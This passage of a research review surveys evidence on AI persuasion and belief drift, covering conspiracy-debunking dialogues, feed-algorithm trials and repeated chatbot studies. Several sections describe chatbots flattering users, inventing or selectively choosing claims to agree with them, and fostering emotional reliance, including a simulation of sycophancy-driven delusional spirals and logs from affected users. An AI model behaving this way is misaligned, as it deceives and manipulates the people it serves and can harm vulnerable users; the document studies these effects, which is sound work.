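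Conspiracy beliefs show a very different pattern. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for about eight minutes. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group that discussed something else, with no significant change 10 days or two months later.

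*Science* later issued an expression of concern about this study. Meagan Phelan, writing for the journal's publisher, explained that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), updated in September 2026, contains data on 748 people from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second. Its summary still reports a fall of about 20 per cent that lasted two months. The 16.8-point figure predates the correction.

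| Study | What changed | Time to follow-up | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opinions on political issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Preference between two candidates | More than 1 month | 34% (interval 23–44%) |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a chosen conspiracy theory | 2 months | No detectable loss |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Opinions on policies | 5–10 months | 14% |

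Part of the spread comes from differences in timing, since the political studies fit a single curve that falls quickly and then flattens. The conspiracy result doesn't fit that curve, possibly because voters keep hearing about candidates and policies from all sides, while someone who has given up a theory about the moon landing may never hear a reply to the chatbot's rebuttal.

The content of the arguments may matter too. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conspiracy conversations at a time. The effect stayed largely intact when the AI gave shorter replies, when people were warned that it would try to persuade them, and when a single message replaced the dialogue. It weakened substantially only when the AI was told to avoid facts and arguments. But the AI in the ten-month study also relied on facts, making about 37 checkable claims per conversation,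 and most of its effect still faded. Facts may be necessary for a large initial change but not enough to make it last.

Two other experiments, on non-political topics, had mixed results. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI at first corrected misconceptions better than a textbook passage. Much of that advantage was gone after two months, though both groups still did better than a control group. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), people became more willing to admit they might be wrong, and the gain was just as large after 14 days as it was at first. This willingness is a general attitude to one's own beliefs, and it may persist differently from a belief about the economy.

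### What the retention figures imply for drift

A constant daily retention rate, *r*, doesn't fit the political results. An *r* of 0.97 would leave about 40 per cent of a push after a month, as in the 2025 study, but almost nothing after ten months, when 14 per cent remained. The results fit better if we assume that 14 per cent of each push never fades and the rest fades by 4 per cent a day.

With the same average push of 0.06 points a day and no feedback, the part of the drift that fades levels off at about 1.3 points, but the lasting part keeps growing. Total drift would be about 2.0 points after 90 days and 4.4 after a year, compared with 1.2 in the simplest model. The calculation combines different studies and is sensitive to the lasting share, for which the confidence interval in the ten-month result runs from about 3 to 26 per cent. Still, the calculation shows that drift could keep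 growing without any feedback if even a small part of each push lasts.

Influence that depends on mood may also have a less lasting effect than an argument. If a bad evening only makes someone's answers gloomier, as Schwarz and Clore's theory suggests, almost none of the effect could remain by morning.

These studies can't provide a value for *g* either. Participants were free to read more about the topic afterwards, so the results already include some feedback from their everyday choices. But they no longer talked to the persuasive chatbot, whereas a user who keeps returning to the same feed gives it new chances to respond to every change in belief. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effects they found. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset in which people discussed the same topic with the same AI model over four weeks, comes closer to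 the situation the equation describes.

### How agreement can reinforce itself

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models one kind of feedback to explain reports of people who became certain of outlandish beliefs during long conversations with chatbots. The simulated user is a perfect statistical reasoner trying to find out whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. In the simulation vaccines are safe, but the user starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the claim is true.

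1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot replies with one claim. With probability *π* it is sycophantic and picks whatever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random and truthfully.
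4. The user updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each claim multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). To become 99 per cent sure of the falsehood, she must hear 12 more claims for it than against it. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of *π* and counted how often this happened within 100 rounds.

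It happened very rarely with an impartial chatbot, significantly more often when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that is always sycophantic conveys no information about the world, so the user becomes certain of whichever opinion she happened to voice first. The chatbot only agrees with each message and has no goal of convincing her of anything.

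To separate agreement from plain error, the researchers also simulated a chatbot that made up random claims regardless of what the user had said. It misled users too, but less often than the sycophantic one at every level of *π* above zero. The difference comes from feedback, since the user's belief affects what she says, and that affects the evidence she receives. The settings above give the chance that the next reply will support the falsehood:

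| User's belief in the falsehood | Impartial chatbot | Sycophantic half the time, may invent claims | Always sycophantic, true claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 40% |
| 75% | 40% | 58% | 52% |
| 95% | 40% | 68% | 62% |

Once the chance exceeds 50 per cent, the replies push her further into error on average. With the chatbot that is sycophantic half the time, she reaches this threshold when she is 60 per cent sure of the falsehood. The threshold is analogous to the value of *g* at which drift no longer has an upper limit.

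The last column shows that accuracy is only a partial defence. In the simulations, restricting a chatbot to true claims made false certainty less common but did not eliminate it, because the chatbot could still choose the claim that suited the user whenever its two pieces of evidence disagreed. With only two pieces, it sometimes had none that suited the user. A chatbot with ten would have at least one true piece of evidence for the falsehood 99 per cent of the time, so the simulations may underestimate how far a well-informed chatbot could mislead with true claims.

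Chandra and colleagues then warned the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She used its replies to estimate *π*, the share that were sycophantic, while also judging the claim itself. False certainty became much rarer, but it was still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above that, the flattery was so obvious that she learned to discount it. A chatbot restricted to true claims did more damage to a warned user than one that could make claims up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

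### What the model assumes about people

Real people can be less rational than the simulated user and still be harder to mislead, so the ideal reasoner is only partly the upper limit on resistance that Chandra and colleagues consider it to be. An unwarned simulated user reasons perfectly from the false assumption that the chatbot picks its evidence at random, and she gives every reply full weight. A stubborn person who treated each claim as half as strong would need 23 more claims for the falsehood than against it, rather than 12, to be misled, and someone who ignored the chatbot would be safe.

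The starting belief also matters. Someone who is 99 per cent sure of the truth voices the falsehood only once in a hundred rounds, so a sycophantic chatbot would mostly confirm her correct belief. The model explains how a real doubt can turn into certainty, but not where an outlandish idea comes from. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) offers a more detailed mathematical treatment and criticises earlier models for relying on informal arguments and case studies to explain the transition to delusion. It uses separate parameters for echoing a user's views and flattering the user.

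Chandra and colleagues' model does not include mood, but mood could affect which opinion the user voices. Suppose the person who lost a job is evenly split on whether anyone over fifty still gets hired, but voices the gloomy view 70 per cent of the time on bad evenings. If the chatbot is sycophantic half the time, the chance that its next reply supports the gloomy view rises from 45 to 55 per cent, enough to push the belief the wrong way. Warm models made more errors with sad users, which suggests that mood could also raise *π*, the rate of sycophancy. Nobody has simulated either possibility over many conversations or tested it on people.

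### What limits drift

The model also leaves out forgetting, so the simulated user keeps every piece of evidence at full strength. If 9 per cent of the accumulated evidence faded between replies, even a chatbot that always agreed could not make her 99 per cent sure. But people probably forget much less than that between two messages on the same evening. Someone who raised the topic only once a day, and lost 4 per cent of the evidence each time, could still reach 99 per cent if the chatbot always agreed. Forgetting at roughly the rate the persuasion studies suggest would slow such a spiral but not prevent it.

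Other sources offer more protection. When the simulated user is nearly certain of the falsehood, five honest reports from elsewhere are enough on average to cancel one reply from a chatbot that always agrees and may invent claims. If the chatbot can use only true claims, two reports are more than enough. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that outside the laboratory, many opposing messages compete for people's attention and users can avoid a source. Someone who gets most of their news from one feed, or discusses a worry only with a chatbot, has less of this protection.

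Exposure is also limited. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes and that it is hard to hold people's attention that long without paying them. This limit matters less for companion chatbots, whose users may choose to talk to them at length.

People also resist persuasion, especially on matters they care about. Among those who called their conspiracy theory extremely important to their view of the world, Costello and colleagues found an effect of only 5.8 points. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether GPT-4 could make some of 1,968 participants more confident of their political views and others less so. It only lowered confidence, and the effect lasted for up to 21 days. This counts against the idea that agreement readily makes people more certain, at least on familiar political issues. The simulated user, by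 contrast, becomes more confident every time the chatbot backs her view. But the experiment doesn't rule out an effect that takes dozens of conversations to appear, or one limited to people who are still undecided.

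## What have long experiments on social media feeds found?

The persuasion studies followed people after a single conversation, but drift would come from a system that someone uses every day. Experiments on social media feeds come closer to that situation. Researchers changed people's real feeds for between a week and several months and compared these people with users whose feeds stayed the same. These trials mainly test the fourth claim in the chain, that effects last or accumulate. None isolated adaptation to a user's mood, and most measured political attitudes rather than beliefs about facts.

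Several of the trials measured affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own political party than towards the other. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed what those users posted. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Facebook hid posts with positive words from some users and posts with negative words from others. Each such post had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For control groups, Facebook hid a similar number of posts at random.

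When users saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction by similar amounts. The effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations.

Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network, but they counted words rather than asking users how they felt. The comparison of word dictionaries with self-reports showed that such counts can measure feelings poorly. Users may have adjusted their tone to suit the feed without any change in mood.

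The researchers also argued that small effects matter on a large platform, because even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. That total is large because Facebook has so many users, so it isn't evidence that any one user's mood would keep changing over months, as drift would require.

The study is now at least as well known for its ethics as for its findings. Its participants had accepted Facebook's general terms, but nobody had asked them about this experiment. Verma, the editor of the journal that published it, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on human research.

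### The 2020 election experiments

Around the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and outside academics ran several trials with users who agreed to take part. Meta paid for the research but could not block publication.

In the trial reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People spent much less time on the platforms. According to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*, material from untrustworthy sources, normally 2.6 per cent of Facebook feeds, increased by 68.8 per cent. Uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent. Yet over three months, the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, polarisation on political issues or political knowledge.

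A second trial reduced how much people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, followed 23,377 users for three months. Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7 per cent in the control group. Sources with no clear political leaning filled more of the gap than sources from the other side. The trial found no detectable change in any of eight measures. These included belief in false claims, one of the few measures of factual belief in these trials.

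Two more trials had similar results. In the first, described in CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*, researchers removed most reshared posts for three months. People knew less about the news afterwards, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. In the second, described in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, researchers removed political ads for the six weeks before the election and detected no effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

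These results are consistent with small effects, because Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. Political posts also made up only about 7 per cent of what the typical user saw, so even a large change in the feed altered a small amount of political material.

The timing may also have mattered. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had disclosed thousands of the company's internal documents, argued in an interview with Stars and Stripes (2023) that Meta had some of its strictest election protections in place during the trials. She also argued that many users had already joined very large groups that would fill even a chronological feed with troubling content. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the trials, acknowledges in Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that the results might differ over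 a longer period or outside an election, and that showing people more of some content might have a stronger effect than showing them less.

News coverage was less careful. Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) inferred the algorithm's effects from a trial that only removed it. Most participants had presumably used the algorithmic feed for years. If it had already changed their views or habits, three months without it might not reverse the change.

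### Turning X's algorithm on and off

To separate the two questions, researchers need people who are not yet using the algorithm. In 2023, X let users choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active US users through a polling company and randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds for seven weeks that summer. X had no part in the study. Of the 4,965 people who completed it, about a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the assignment switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

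Switching the algorithm on moved political opinions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). This figure combines answers to questions about policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off moved opinions by about 0.02 SD, which is not clearly different from zero. If the effect were reversible, switching off should have moved opinions about 0.12 SD in a liberal direction, but the estimate is precise enough to make that unlikely.

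| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican policy priorities (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Neither change had a significant effect on party identification, affective polarisation or well-being, so a trial that measured only polarisation would have missed the effect on views about current events. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks, whereas these views are more flexible.

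To find out why the effect went only one way, the researchers recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more conservative posts, more posts from political activists, and less than half as many from news organisations. The researchers also checked which accounts 2,387 participants followed after the seven weeks. People whose algorithm had been switched on were more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching it off did not significantly change whom people followed.

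These choices changed what people would see even without the algorithm. Among participants who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm for seven weeks ended up with 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched. In the drift equation, *g* represents this kind of feedback. This feedback may explain why Meta's chronological feeds had no detectable effect, since people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm.

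However, this explanation has not been fully tested. The study assigned feeds at random, but people had chosen their original setting themselves. Those who had picked the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more frequent users. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these people may also differ in ways nobody measured, such as wanting more control over what they see. The study also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would test more directly whether the new opinions last.

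The direction of the change reflects what X's algorithm promoted in 2023. The effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

### Hostile posts, anger and sadness

Most feed trials measure attitudes with a survey outside the feed, so they can't show how people feel while scrolling. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) measured both emotions and attitudes, inside the feed and afterwards. Their ten-day trial on X in the summer of 2024 included 1,256 Democrats and Republicans.

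A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party or support for partisan violence. After three days with unchanged feeds, a browser extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group. For another group, it added hostile posts that suited the user's politics. Each group had its own control group with an unchanged feed. The table gives the differences from the controls on scales from 0 to 100.

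| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked after the trial | +2.11 | −2.48 |

Attitudes towards the other party still differed the day after the trial, but the final survey found no significant difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues think the emotional effects were short-lived. That fits the idea that a passing emotion can leave a longer-lasting attitude, but the emotion questions in the two surveys were different. In the feed, people rated how angry or sad they were, while in the final survey they reported how often they had felt various emotions on social media over the past week. The second question may have been less sensitive.

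The trial also cannot show that anger caused the change in attitude, because the hostile posts could have made people angry and, separately, given them reasons to dislike the other party. Nobody followed the participants beyond the day after the trial, so how long the change lasted is unknown.

Participants with the reduced feed saw 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than their controls, while those with the increased feed saw only 23 per cent more, with about 11 posts added a day on average. Yet the two groups' attitudes changed by similar amounts. This gives some support to Malhotra's suggestion that adding content may have a stronger effect than removing it, though the confidence intervals are wide and the added posts were chosen to match the user's politics.

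### Five new rankings on three platforms

The longest of these trials tested whether feeds could make people less hostile to the other party. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to alter what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US election. They compared five ways of ranking content with the platforms' normal feeds. One raised posts with compassion or careful reasoning and lowered posts with insults or outrage. Another added articles from reliable news outlets across the political spectrum, and a third showed posts that challenged stereotypes about each party.

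On average, the five new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD. The gap in warmth between the two parties, one part of that measure, shrank by about 1.5 points from an average of around 40, but this change was only borderline statistically significant. The news ranking and the one that demoted insults had the largest effects, at 0.044 and 0.042 SD, but the sample was too small to tell whether they really worked better than the others.

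The trial found no effect on well-being. The researchers also placed a question in the feed asking whether reading it that day had made people "angry, sad, or disgusted". The answers did not differ between the groups, but with only 2,297 answers, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. People did report slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD.

The trial ran for six months, but the new rankings started between early September and late October, depending on the ranking and the platform, so participants had them for less than five months before the final survey of their attitudes in mid-January. The extension worked only on computers, where participants actively used the three platforms for an average of less than nine minutes a day in total. Their phones showed the normal feeds. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, although the share who dropped out was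 similar in all groups.

### Do small effects grow?

The trials' effects on attitudes were small or too small to detect, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from this. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Andrew Guess, opens with the suggestion that algorithms may not be to blame for polarisation. On this reading, if changing a feed for three months barely affects people, there is little to fear from feeds. The opposite reading is that an effect measured over a few weeks will grow with time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* describes the effects of changing an algorithm as permanent and "potentially compounding".

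The seven-week result on X is consistent with both an effect that levels off and one that keeps growing. Under the drift equation, if people lose 5 per cent of the drift each day, the effect after a year would be 0.13 SD, hardly more than after seven weeks. It would be 0.30 SD with a net daily loss of 1 per cent, and 0.89 SD with no loss.

Most of the effect of X's algorithm seems to appear within weeks and then level off. If the effect kept growing for years, people who had used the algorithm all along should be clearly more conservative than people who had used it for only seven weeks, but in the table above the two groups look almost the same. For example, anti-Zelensky sentiment was 41.0 per cent among the long-standing users and 40.9 per cent among the new ones, compared with 33.4 per cent among those who stayed on the chronological feed.

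The comparison is weaker than the main experiment because length of time using the algorithm was not randomly assigned. The long-standing users may have started out more liberal, which would hide a larger effect. X's algorithm may also have changed after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The war in Ukraine and the investigations into Trump were fairly recent issues, so years of earlier use would have had little chance to affect opinions about them.

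The trials of affective polarisation do not show effects growing over time either. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, a week of altered feeds changed warmth towards the other party by 2 to 2.5 points. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, several months of altered feeds changed the gap between the parties by about 1.5 points. If effects added up week after week, the longer trial should have found a much larger one. But the two trials used different rankings and slightly different measures, and Piccardi and colleagues' participants averaged 44 minutes a day on X, far more than the other trial's participants spent on all three platforms.

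Stray and colleagues think their trial lasted long enough for the effect to level off, since users tend to adjust to a new algorithm within about three months. This is hard to reconcile with compounding in individual users. They surveyed people both before the election and in January, so their data could help show whether the effect kept growing, but their published estimates combine the two surveys.

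The effect could also grow if a platform changed everyone's feed at once. People who see less hostile content may share less of it, and journalists and politicians may write differently when an algorithm rewards different posts. A trial that alters a few thousand individual feeds cannot detect these wider effects. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes the same point about the Meta trials. In that study, users felt worse about the other side after reading posts chosen by an engagement-based algorithm than after reading chronological ones, but it is unclear whether the feeling lasted.

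The evidence suggests that changing a feed for weeks or months can shift some attitudes by up to about a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The shift may outlast the algorithm if the algorithm changes whom people follow. There is little sign that the shift keeps growing in the same person, but nobody has tracked a randomly assigned group long enough to rule that out.

### Implications for mood adaptation

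The trial on X gives a rough idea of how much mood adaptation could have contributed on that platform. A chronological feed does not respond to mood, but it also removes every other kind of personalisation, so the 0.12 SD is the effect of the whole algorithm. Nobody has tested whether the algorithm responded to signs of mood. If it did, its response accounted for only part of the 0.12 SD, unless other parts of the algorithm pushed opinions the other way. Isolating such a small part would take a much larger trial.

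This estimate does not apply to a feed that exploits moods more effectively than X's did in 2023. It also covers only changes that most users share. A mood-adaptive feed might make one person more pessimistic about work and another more suspicious of doctors, depending on what each lingers on when feeling low. Two users could even move in opposite directions on the same question and leave the average unchanged. All of these trials mainly compared averages, so they could have missed such changes.

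Piccardi and colleagues' results are the most relevant to mood because they show that a feed's ranking can make people angrier while they are using the feed. A feed could therefore make someone angry with one post and then show them another that is more persuasive to an angry reader, like the infuriating warnings in DeSteno and colleagues' experiments. No feed trial has tested whether showing posts in that order changes what people believe.

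## What have repeated conversations with chatbots been found to change?

Researchers have also run several trials in which people talked to a chatbot repeatedly over five days to six weeks. Like the feed experiments, these trials mainly test the fourth claim in the chain, that effects last or accumulate. None varied how the chatbot responded to mood, and none included a comparison chatbot that couldn't detect feelings from the user's words.

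Overall, the trials found clearer changes in how people relate to chatbots than in what they believe about the world. Someone can grow fond of a chatbot or ask it for more advice without changing their mind about anything. But a person who uses a chatbot more often gives it more chances to influence them, which is one form of the feedback *g* in the drift equation.

### Closeness, reliance and advice-seeking

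The shortest of these trials, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), had 992 people talk to a Google DeepMind chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, about topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship. For one group, the chatbot had no stored information about the user. For another, it had summaries of the earlier conversations, and for a third, a summary of a long questionnaire about the person's life, habits and personality.

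With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. Stored information made no detectable difference to these changes. Average closeness was 4.16 without it, 4.18 with summaries of past conversations and 4.22 with the questionnaire. Every group talked to a chatbot, so some of the increase may have come from getting used to the study.

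After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with access to past conversations had none to draw on yet, so it differed from the ordinary chatbot only in its instructions on how to personalise. Those instructions may explain the difference, as they might in the heart-rate experiment.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with 1,364 people. Three groups, each with a different chatbot, discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks, while a fourth group used no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot supported participants' views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one raised counterarguments.

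People generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family. This preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) among people who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. Most of this difference appeared early, and it persisted for the three weeks. People who used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7), although they spent about as much time with others.

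For *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, 981 participants said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a person. They could choose both.

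| Daily topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a person, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Their own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The non-personal group also had a month of practice with ChatGPT, yet its preferences hardly changed, so familiarity with the technology can't explain the shift towards AI in the other groups. The shift away from people was clear only in the personal group. The groups started from different levels, which the analysis took into account. These are stated preferences, and nobody tracked whom participants turned to afterwards.

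People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. But people who bring more problems to a chatbot probably receive more validation, so the validation may not have caused the preference.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how attachment develops. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five levels of relationship-seeking behavior. At the highest level, the chatbot joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and showed a personal interest in the user. At the lowest, it was cold and formal.

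In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging out of 100 than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions over the whole month. It grew in all groups, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues conclude that people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. The month of conversations had no detectable benefit for participants' psychological or social health.

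Reliance on the chatbot also grew over time, especially among people assigned to discuss emotional topics. In the first week, they relied on it 7.2 points more than people assigned to debate British policy, and in the fourth week, 10.1 points more. This is one of the few effects in these trials that clearly grew, but a month is too short to show where it would level off.

The trials had conflicting results on whether people come to feel better understood. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, this feeling grew slightly over three weeks with the sycophantic and neutral chatbots, although neither kept a record of earlier conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a similar measure fell by 1.7 points a week. The studies used different chatbots and asked different questions, either of which may explain the conflict.

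*Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes the longest trial, which tested a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Users' ratings of the chatbot improved modestly over six weeks, but making it more empathetic had no consistent effect on those ratings. Eighteen participants dropped out before the end, which makes the result less certain.

### Beliefs about the world

The Talk2AI project comes closest to measuring a change of belief over time. Its 770 Italian participants each discussed one topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with a chatbot in four weekly conversations. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they still held their original position and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) analysed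 their answers.

Most people who began with strong convictions kept them through all four sessions, but their reports of changing their opinion varied more. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that people can feel influenced by an argument without giving up their position, and caution against treating the reports as a direct measure of lasting change.

The project's design may have encouraged people to resist. According to *Talk2AI*, the model had hidden instructions to point out fallacies in the user's opening message, and on-screen prompts encouraged users to challenge its replies. A chatbot that agreed with people might affect their convictions differently. The project also had no comparison group that didn't talk to the chatbot, so it can't show how much these convictions would have changed anyway.

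In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, and their certainty did not grow during the trial. The sycophantic chatbot also had no detectable effect on how willing people were to admit that they might be wrong. Most people therefore don't seem to react like the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model of delusional spirals, at least to a few weeks of agreement about personal problems. But these conversations were much less intensive than those in the reported cases of delusion.

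A chatbot can also affect how well people judge new claims. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 67 people in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

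Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because people missed more fakes. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues think participants may have come to rely on the chatbot, but because every participant used it, tiredness or boredom with the task could also explain the decline.

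Participants also agreed with the chatbot more often as the month went on. The researchers measured agreement by counting phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense", and it rose from 23.0 per cent (the paper also gives 20.9) to 28.5 per cent. This shows a change in how people talked to the chatbot, not necessarily in what they believed. Agreeing more was also fairly reasonable, because the researchers had removed every item the chatbot misjudged in testing.

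### Beliefs about the chatbot

Repeated conversations seem to have a clearer effect on what people think of AI itself. Kirk and colleagues found that participants' beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious had shifted after four weeks. People also saw the relationship-seeking versions as more like a friend and less like a tool. In the five-day trial, people in all groups became more accepting of sharing intimate information with chatbots and of seeking friendship from them.

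People may also carry their impressions of one chatbot over to another. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 110 people who already used an AI companion and had them talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their impressions of it had begun to resemble their impressions of their own companion. The study had no comparison group of people without companions.

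Changes like these could make later persuasion easier. In the Talk2AI data, people who trusted language models more also reported larger changes of opinion. If months of friendly conversation increase trust, a user might accept a claim in June that they would have questioned in January. No trial has followed people through both the increase in trust and the later persuasion.

### How much does stored information matter?

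Kirk and colleagues also gave some participants a chatbot with access to earlier conversations, but this did not make it more likeable, engaging or helpful. Together with the five-day trial and the small gains from tailoring in political persuasion, this result counts against the idea that a chatbot becomes much more influential just by knowing more about someone. Participants in the five-day trial did notice the personalisation, and rated the personalised chatbots as clearly more tailored to them.

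The evidence doesn't rule out smaller effects. In the five-day trial, the difference in closeness between the chatbot with access to past conversations and the ordinary one was 0.03 points, but the data are consistent with a difference anywhere from about −0.23 to +0.28. People's disclosure of personal information also grew faster with the chatbot that had access to past conversations, although they did not report being more open. A chatbot that stores what people say may therefore collect more personal information. Akbulut and colleagues add that in Kirk and colleagues' trial, access to past conversations made people more likely to see the AI as a friend and to think of AI as conscious.

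These results provide little evidence about mood adaptation, which depends on how a person feels now. The stored information described the person's circumstances, personality and past conversations. A chatbot can respond to a sad message without any stored information.

### Chat logs from delusional spirals

The trials found modest average effects, but some people report serious harm from long conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 such users, which contain 391,562 messages. All 19 had shown signs of delusions, which are beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half involved the idea that the AI was sentient.

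Some participants uploaded their logs through an online survey, which the researchers advertised to people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI, and journalists referred some participants. The researchers left out logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no signs of delusion.

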